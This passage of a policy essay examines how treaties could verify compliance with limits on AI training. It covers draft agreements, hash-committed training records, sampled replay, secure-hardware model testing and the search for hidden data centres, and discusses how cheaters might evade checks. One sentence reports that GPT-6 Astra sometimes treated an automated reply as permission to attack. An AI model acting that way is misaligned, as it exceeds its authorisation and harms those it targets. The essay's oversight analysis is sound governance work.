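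The burden of proof could also rise with the severity of the measure, as it might for a whistleblower's report. One credible flag might be enough to justify a second test and a halt of a few days to await the results. To extend the halt, the government would have to use the new evidence to show that danger was more likely than not. Developers would have a reason to cooperate because delaying the tests would prolong the halt. An international body could adopt the same sequence, but it would need the home state's courts to enforce the order for the second test.

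## Draft treaties and technical means of checking without exposing secrets

Under a treaty, an international body would not have to rely on a home state's courts each time it wanted evidence, because governments would have agreed in advance what developers had to hand over. Governments have not negotiated such a treaty, but researchers have drafted versions. The draft agreement on superintelligence that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is unusually specific about who would see what. It assumes governments have already decided to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Its rules on information are therefore mainly for checking whether everyone is obeying a ban, and much less for judging whether a ban is necessary.

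### What states would declare

The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a third of what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval, and smaller ones need none. Any computing cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to be in a declared facility.

| Subject | What the state declares | When |
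|---|---|---|
| Chip clusters | Location, type, number and connections of the chips, with serial numbers where available | Within 120 days, then at least every 90 days |
| Movements of chips | Each planned transfer, which needs approval | At least 14 days before |
| Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ | All training code and data, and the expected number of calculations | Before the run starts |
| Use of declared chips | Possibly the jobs they run, if inspectors choose this method | Continuously |

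A new technical body would receive these declarations. Before a medium-sized run could begin, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the training site and approve the run in writing. The body's staff could read the training data under supervision, but inspectors could not take data or storage devices away. They could ask for checkpoints, including the finished model, and the body could halt the run if it saw worrying capabilities or behaviour.

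At the data centres, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and repeat some of the declared work. If they could not tell whether the chips were being used for something forbidden, the owner would have to switch them off. Anthropic's draft bill, by contrast, requires the government to prove danger with evidence that the developer holds.

Military and intelligence data centres could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other countries may find this unfair. This arrangement also gives a government a reason to describe an ordinary data centre as a military one, as North Korea did with its nuclear waste sites.

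### Why the United States and China would see everything

An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement. The technical body would have to give both countries everything it received or produced that was relevant to compliance, and under the draft it "does not filter or withhold information" from them. Scher and colleagues expect each country to insist on analyzing the information with its own intelligence services. If the body sent only summaries, each country would have to trust that the other had not influenced what they said.

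The draft does not fully reconcile this rule with its protections for secrets. Under one article, countries will not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. But the technical body can collect checkpoints, and if a checkpoint counts as information relevant to compliance, the body would have to give American models to China and Chinese models to the United States. Excluding weights from the rule would fix this. One of the proposed preliminary stages already has the two countries make yearly confidential disclosures to each other that leave out weights and algorithms.

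The rule also makes it dangerous to supply intelligence. The technical body would have no spies and would rely on what members told it. Members would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other lawful means of surveillance, but would not have to share what they found. Suppose France had a source inside a Chinese laboratory. If France told the technical body, the body would have to tell China. Iran complained that it had to answer documents it could not examine. Telling China would avoid that unfairness, but the source might be imprisoned. France would probably tell only the United States, or nobody.

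Other members would have few rights to information. They would send representatives to the division that decides which research to restrict. The technical body "may" tell them which tests it has run on a model and give them a summary of the results. The Council may invite selected countries to its discussions and show them sensitive material. The body's director may release details to members or the public if this might reduce the chance of human extinction. None of these disclosures is required, and the Council appoints the director and can dismiss him or her. India or Brazil would have to open its data centres without any guarantee of seeing the evidence that American and Chinese data centres were complying.

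Scher and colleagues defend the Council's small size by arguing that it reflects who leads in AI and that fewer members can change the rules faster. They also expect that other powerful states might join. The argument about speed is reasonable, but a small Council would leave most governments in the same position as with Fable 5, when they had to live with a decision without having seen the evidence behind it.

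### Challenge inspections

A member that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection. Once the Council approved, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Officials from another member could watch the site in the meantime and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the host and the country that made the request would approve the inspection team. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year unless the Council changed the limit. The 24-hour deadline is far shorter than the delay in North Korea, where the IAEA's special inspection had still not happened when the case reached the Security Council.

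But the Council has to approve inspections by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own soil. The draft is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which handles this problem better. A challenge inspection there goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop it, so the accused country cannot block it alone.

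If either country used its veto, the other could still act on its own intelligence. It could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, take what the draft calls "protective actions", which include sabotaging or bombing a data centre. A veto would therefore be risky, but the other country would then be deciding whether to attack based on intelligence that no neutral inspector had checked.

### A phased agency and a compute pause button

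In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a milder arrangement that would develop over years or decades. His International AI Agency would promote the safe development of AI as well as check on it. National institutes would begin by testing new models, then share data with one another and agree on common standards at summits. The agency would compare what companies published with what independent testers found, and try out remote monitoring. It would inspect data centres only in the last phase. Its inspectors might check only randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the monitoring features, so they would learn little about the models.

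Some of the early phases have happened, since AISI has tested many new models and published joint evaluations with its American counterpart. But the White House's request in September 2026 that companies hold models back from AISI shows how easily sharing can stop, even between close allies. Belfield also thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies without China, partly because of fears of Chinese espionage. Countries would join to keep their access to advanced chips, which members would not sell to states that failed to meet the agency's standards. Such an agency could learn very little about Chinese developers, though it could learn a good deal about American ones.

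Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe a "Compute Pause Button". Like Buterin's soft pause, it would act on computing rather than individual models. Chips would have built-in limits on how much training they could do, and a global registry would record who owned them. Sellers would check buyers' identities, and governments would control exports and production. Auditors would examine supply chains and computing logs.

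| | Draft superintelligence agreement | Belfield's agency | Compute pause button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop large training runs | Bring national rules into line and check them | Prevent runs above a computing limit |
| Main declarations | Chips, and the code and data of medium-sized runs | Planned frontier runs, risk assessments, large data centres | Chips, their buyers and their use |
| Checks | Permanent monitoring and challenge inspections | Remote monitoring, then audits of random chips | Audits of supply chains and logs |
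| China | Shares control with the United States | Probably outside | Inside a global regime |

The pause button would need the least private evidence, because an auditor can count chips and calculations without learning what a model can do. That makes it easier for companies to accept, but also means someone else would have to decide when to use it. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the mechanisms, particularly the hardware changes, are not ready for use, and do not assume that there is political will.

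### How chemical weapons inspectors protect trade secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, lets inspectors into private factories and secret military sites. Its answer to the fear of spying is managed access. In a challenge inspection, the host may take these precautions:

- remove sensitive papers and cover equipment or displays
- log off computers
- restrict the analysis of samples to whether banned or controlled chemicals are present
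- let inspectors enter only a certain number of rooms, which they choose at random
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to a particular area

In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has kept from the inspectors has nothing to do with chemical weapons. It can choose how to show this. If it covers a control panel, for example, it might let the inspectors trace the pipes that lead away from the panel. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so experience with managed access comes mostly from exercises and routine visits.

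Inspectors' instruments can also run in a mode that identifies only chemicals on an agreed list. A factory can then prove that its tanks contain no nerve agent without revealing the recipe for its paint. An inspector of AI developers could similarly search training data for banned biological sequences and learn nothing about the rest of the data.

Trade secrets caused more trouble in negotiations over biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans such weapons but has never had an inspectorate. In 1995 governments began work on a protocol to add inspections. The American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against it because it feared losing trade secrets, according to Belfield. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and security secrets at risk.

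The drug companies had more reason to oppose inspections than paint makers would, because a microbe that a company has spent years improving may be its most valuable product, and a rival that obtained a few cells could grow more. The weights of an AI model are similar, since whoever copies them has the whole product. AI developers may therefore oppose inspections as the drug companies did, unless inspectors can examine a model without being able to take it. The American chemical industry, however, took part in trial inspections and supported the chemical weapons treaty, so companies do not always resist once they know what an inspection involves.

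### Fixing the training record in advance

Technology could allow an inspector to check a file without reading it. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle reveal violations without the others. Whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence make up the three layers that depend on people. The other three use security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. These technical layers are meant to let inspectors confirm what a developer did without seeing its models, data or code.

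One way to check a training run is to make the developer commit to its records before it knows which ones inspectors will examine.

1. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint at the end of every short segment, along with the data and code it used.
2. It puts each file through a hash function, a formula that turns a file of any size into a short code, and sends only the codes to the inspectors.
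3. After training, the inspectors choose some segments at random.
4. The developer loads the files for those segments into a small computing cluster that both sides have inspected and guard together. The cluster calculates the codes again to confirm that the files have not changed.
5. The cluster repeats each segment from its opening checkpoint and compares the result with the closing checkpoint. It tells the inspectors only whether they match.

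A code from a good hash function reveals practically nothing about a large file, but changing one character of the file produces a different code. The developer therefore can't rewrite its records undetected after learning what inspectors want to see. If a developer has submitted the code for a checkpoint and later can't produce the file, inspectors also know that evidence is missing.

### How many segments to repeat

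Suppose that a 90-day training run has 20,000 segments of about six and a half minutes each, and that 5% of them are false. Perhaps the developer trained on forbidden data and recorded something else. Inspectors repeat 60 segments at random. The chance that they catch at least one false segment is:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 1 − 0.046 = 95%

The inspectors would repeat only 0.3% of the run. On a cluster a tenth as powerful as the original, this would take a little under three days. If the run were divided into 2,000 longer segments instead, the chance of detection would be much the same, but the work would take 27 days. Shorter segments save inspectors time but require the developer to store more checkpoints. If each checkpoint takes up two terabytes, 20,000 of them take up 40,000 terabytes.

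Smaller deceptions are much harder to catch:

| Share of segments that are false | Chance of catching one with 60 repeats | With 300 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 26% |

Sampling is therefore good at exposing a developer that has misdescribed a large part of its training. It would probably miss a few hours of forbidden training at the end of a run the developer otherwise described accurately, and those hours could teach the model something dangerous. To reduce this risk, inspectors could always repeat certain segments, such as the last ones, and choose the rest at random.

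Honest developers may also fail the test. AI chips can round numbers slightly differently each time they do the same calculation, so a repeated segment may not match exactly. If 0.5% of honest segments fail to match, an honest developer has a 26% chance of at least one mismatch in 60 segments. Inspectors can allow small differences, but a dishonest developer might then hide changes within that margin.

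A single mismatch should lead to more tests before anyone makes an accusation. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of responses to ambiguous evidence: asking for an explanation, investigating further, demanding more intrusive checks in one place, and temporarily stopping a computing cluster.

A developer could also design code or data to look innocent when inspectors repeat a segment of the training. Baker and colleagues list better tests for such tricks as an unsolved research problem. Even without tricks, a match shows only that the developer described its training correctly. Inspectors still have to examine the data and test the model to see whether the training broke the rules.

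### Testing a model inside secure hardware

A feature called Confidential Computing could let inspectors run those tests without receiving the model's weights. The two sides first agree on a testing program and read its code. The developer encrypts its model, the inspectors encrypt their questions, and each side lets only that program, on a particular chip, decrypt its material. The chip runs the program in a protected area that neither side can look into, then digitally signs the result to prove that it came from the agreed program. Because the developer never sees the questions, it can't train the model to pass them.

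This works only if the chip is running the software it is reported to run. Another feature, secure boot, checks this when the chip starts and blocks unapproved software from loading. Inspectors would also need a way to tell if someone had tampered with the chip.

A dishonest inspector might write a test whose answers leak the model's weights. The two sides can prevent this by limiting how much information leaves the site. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 16 trillion bits. If each test returns only "pass" or "fail", which is one bit, then 10,000 tests release at most 10,000 bits, and copying the whole model would take 16 trillion tests.

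The same limit protects ideas less well. A 3,000-character page is about 24,000 bits and could describe a valuable training technique, so a patient spy might extract that description over many inspections. To prevent this, the approved program would also have to restrict which questions the tests could include.

Strict limits on output also make the test less informative. AISI had to read GPT-6 Astra's reasoning to discover that the model sometimes treated an automated reply as permission to attack. If a deciding body had seen only "pass" or "fail", a fail would have alerted it to the attacks without explaining them, and a pass could have hidden cheating. Baker and colleagues consider letting people or AI agents question a model repeatedly, and note that using people makes secrets harder to protect. As a compromise, a few inspectors could read transcripts on site after a model failed a test,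 and take away only their conclusions.

According to Baker and colleagues, many of the parts existed as of 2025, but hardly anyone had combined them to check on an uncooperative state.

| Method | What existed in 2025 | What still needed work |
|---|---|---|
| Committing to records | Hash functions, which ordinary software uses every day | Agreement on which records developers must keep |
| Repeating samples of training | Proposed methods | Detecting code and data designed to fool the check; building jointly guarded clusters |
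| Testing in secure hardware | Versions that Nvidia, Google, Huawei and others had built or announced | Chips that a determined state cannot break into |
| Intercepting data between chips | Perhaps some suitable devices | Proving from the data that a cluster ran only the declared job |
| Measuring power use | Ordinary power meters | Calculating how much power a declared job should need |

The most practical experience comes from a pilot in which AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined (a non-profit that develops privacy software) used Confidential Computing to keep safety evaluations confidential. Because Anthropic took part willingly, the pilot could show that the method works between cooperating parties, but not that it would withstand a government trying to break it.

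### Looking for an undeclared data centre

Repeating segments tests whether a company's records are correct, but not whether they are complete. All 60 repeated segments could match while the same company trained a forbidden model in another building. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will choose the violation inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors catch false records 95% of the time but find hidden data centres only 30% of the time, a well-informed cheat will build a hidden data centre, and the whole system is only about 30% effective.

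Inside a declared data centre, inspectors can account for the chips' time, as in the earlier example of the company with 100,000 chips. Power meters help because busy chips use more electricity, but the measurements would have to be very accurate to enforce the draft's limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that 10,000 H100 chips could reach 10²⁴ calculations in about 1.2 days. That is 1.3% of what those chips can do in 90 days, so a 2% error over that period could hide an entire forbidden run.

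The technical methods that Baker and colleagues describe are mainly for much larger violations, involving thousands of chips working for several months. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 2,000 H100 chips working for 60 days could do about ten times as many calculations as the draft allows. The draft compensates by keeping inspectors on site and restricting the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training needed much faster connections than running a finished model, so slow cables could let a data centre serve customers but not train large models.

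To find data centres that nobody has declared, inspectors could compare chip sales with declarations. Suppose that manufacturers' records show a country buying a million H100 chips. Its declarations list 930,000, and inspectors have certified the destruction of 40,000:

1,000,000 − 930,000 − 40,000 = 30,000 chips unaccounted for

Many of these might be in small clusters that the draft does not require anyone to declare. But if they were all in one place, they could exceed the limit in less than ten hours. The calculation also misses chips that never appeared in the country's sales records. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China by 2025.

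Inspectors would therefore also need evidence from outside the supply chain. Satellites can spot the buildings, power lines and waste heat of a data centre with more than 10,000 chips. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of electricity, to check nobody had converted one into a data centre. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 chips would be fairly easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult. For smaller sites, inspectors would depend more on technicians, suppliers and other insiders willing to talk.

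### Whether states would agree

Scher and colleagues accept that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to sign an AI treaty, but argue that leaders would act if they understood the danger, since even a 10% chance of human extinction should be reason enough. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as shocks that led to quick international cooperation, in the first case even between rivals. They also expect confidential methods of checking to reduce the drawbacks of an agreement.

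This hope is circular, because leaders might need to see private evidence before they became frightened enough to sign the treaty that would reveal it. Scher and colleagues partly avoid this problem by starting with smaller steps. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and limited public disclosures. They would then tell each other each year about the purpose and capabilities of their most consequential systems, and give notice of large training runs. Each step might supply evidence that justified the next. But if an early disclosure showed one country that it was ahead, that country might prefer to keep its lead.

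### Whether inspectors could trust the hardware

A government that owns a data centre has months to take chips apart, attach its own equipment and look for flaws. It may also control the companies that supply the chips. China would have reason to suspect that American designers had hidden a backdoor in their chips, and the United States would suspect the same of Chinese chips. Baker and colleagues acknowledge there is reason to expect existing versions of Confidential Computing to be vulnerable to hacking. They propose open designs that experts from both sides could examine, and scans of finished chips to check that they match the designs. When they wrote, nobody could reliably do such scans at scale.

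Their broader answer is to use several layers, so that a cheater would have to defeat all of them. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, together they would have an 87.5% chance. The benefit would be smaller if one supplier made both the chips and the sensors, because a single hidden flaw could defeat both layers. Combining a technical layer with interviews or whistleblowers would help, because an engineer could still report a violation that a flawed chip missed.

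Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure mechanisms inside chips would take two to five years to develop. Until then, they would keep inspectors in data centres and switch off any chips the inspectors could not monitor, so the agreement would need many inspectors who understood AI and whom both the United States and China would accept.

### Whether a confirmed record shows danger

Even with a perfect record of how a company trained a model, a deciding body would not know whether the model was dangerous. Baker and colleagues recommend cautious limits where nobody can define the danger precisely. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue against using tests of dangerous capabilities as the main trigger for a pause, because testers can't look for failures that nobody has imagined. They would instead use a computing limit as the trigger and adjust it based on broad tests of ability. If a new model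 matched an older one with less computing, experts would lower the limit.

Those adjustments could soon become impractical. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, a run of 10²⁴ calculations would achieve what once took 27 times as many. To keep the same degree of control, the threshold for declaring a cluster would have to fall from 16 chips to less than one. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research into more efficient training. Inspectors would then have to track researchers as well as chips, for which the paper's proposed methods are interviews, records of where researchers work, and American and Chinese auditors inside selected organisations.

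The draft lets its technical body test models to see whether the limits need changing, but only models that developers train, or train further, under the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ calculations, and the most dangerous models would probably be among those that existed before the ban. A deciding body would need a separate right to test any pre-ban models that developers left unchanged.
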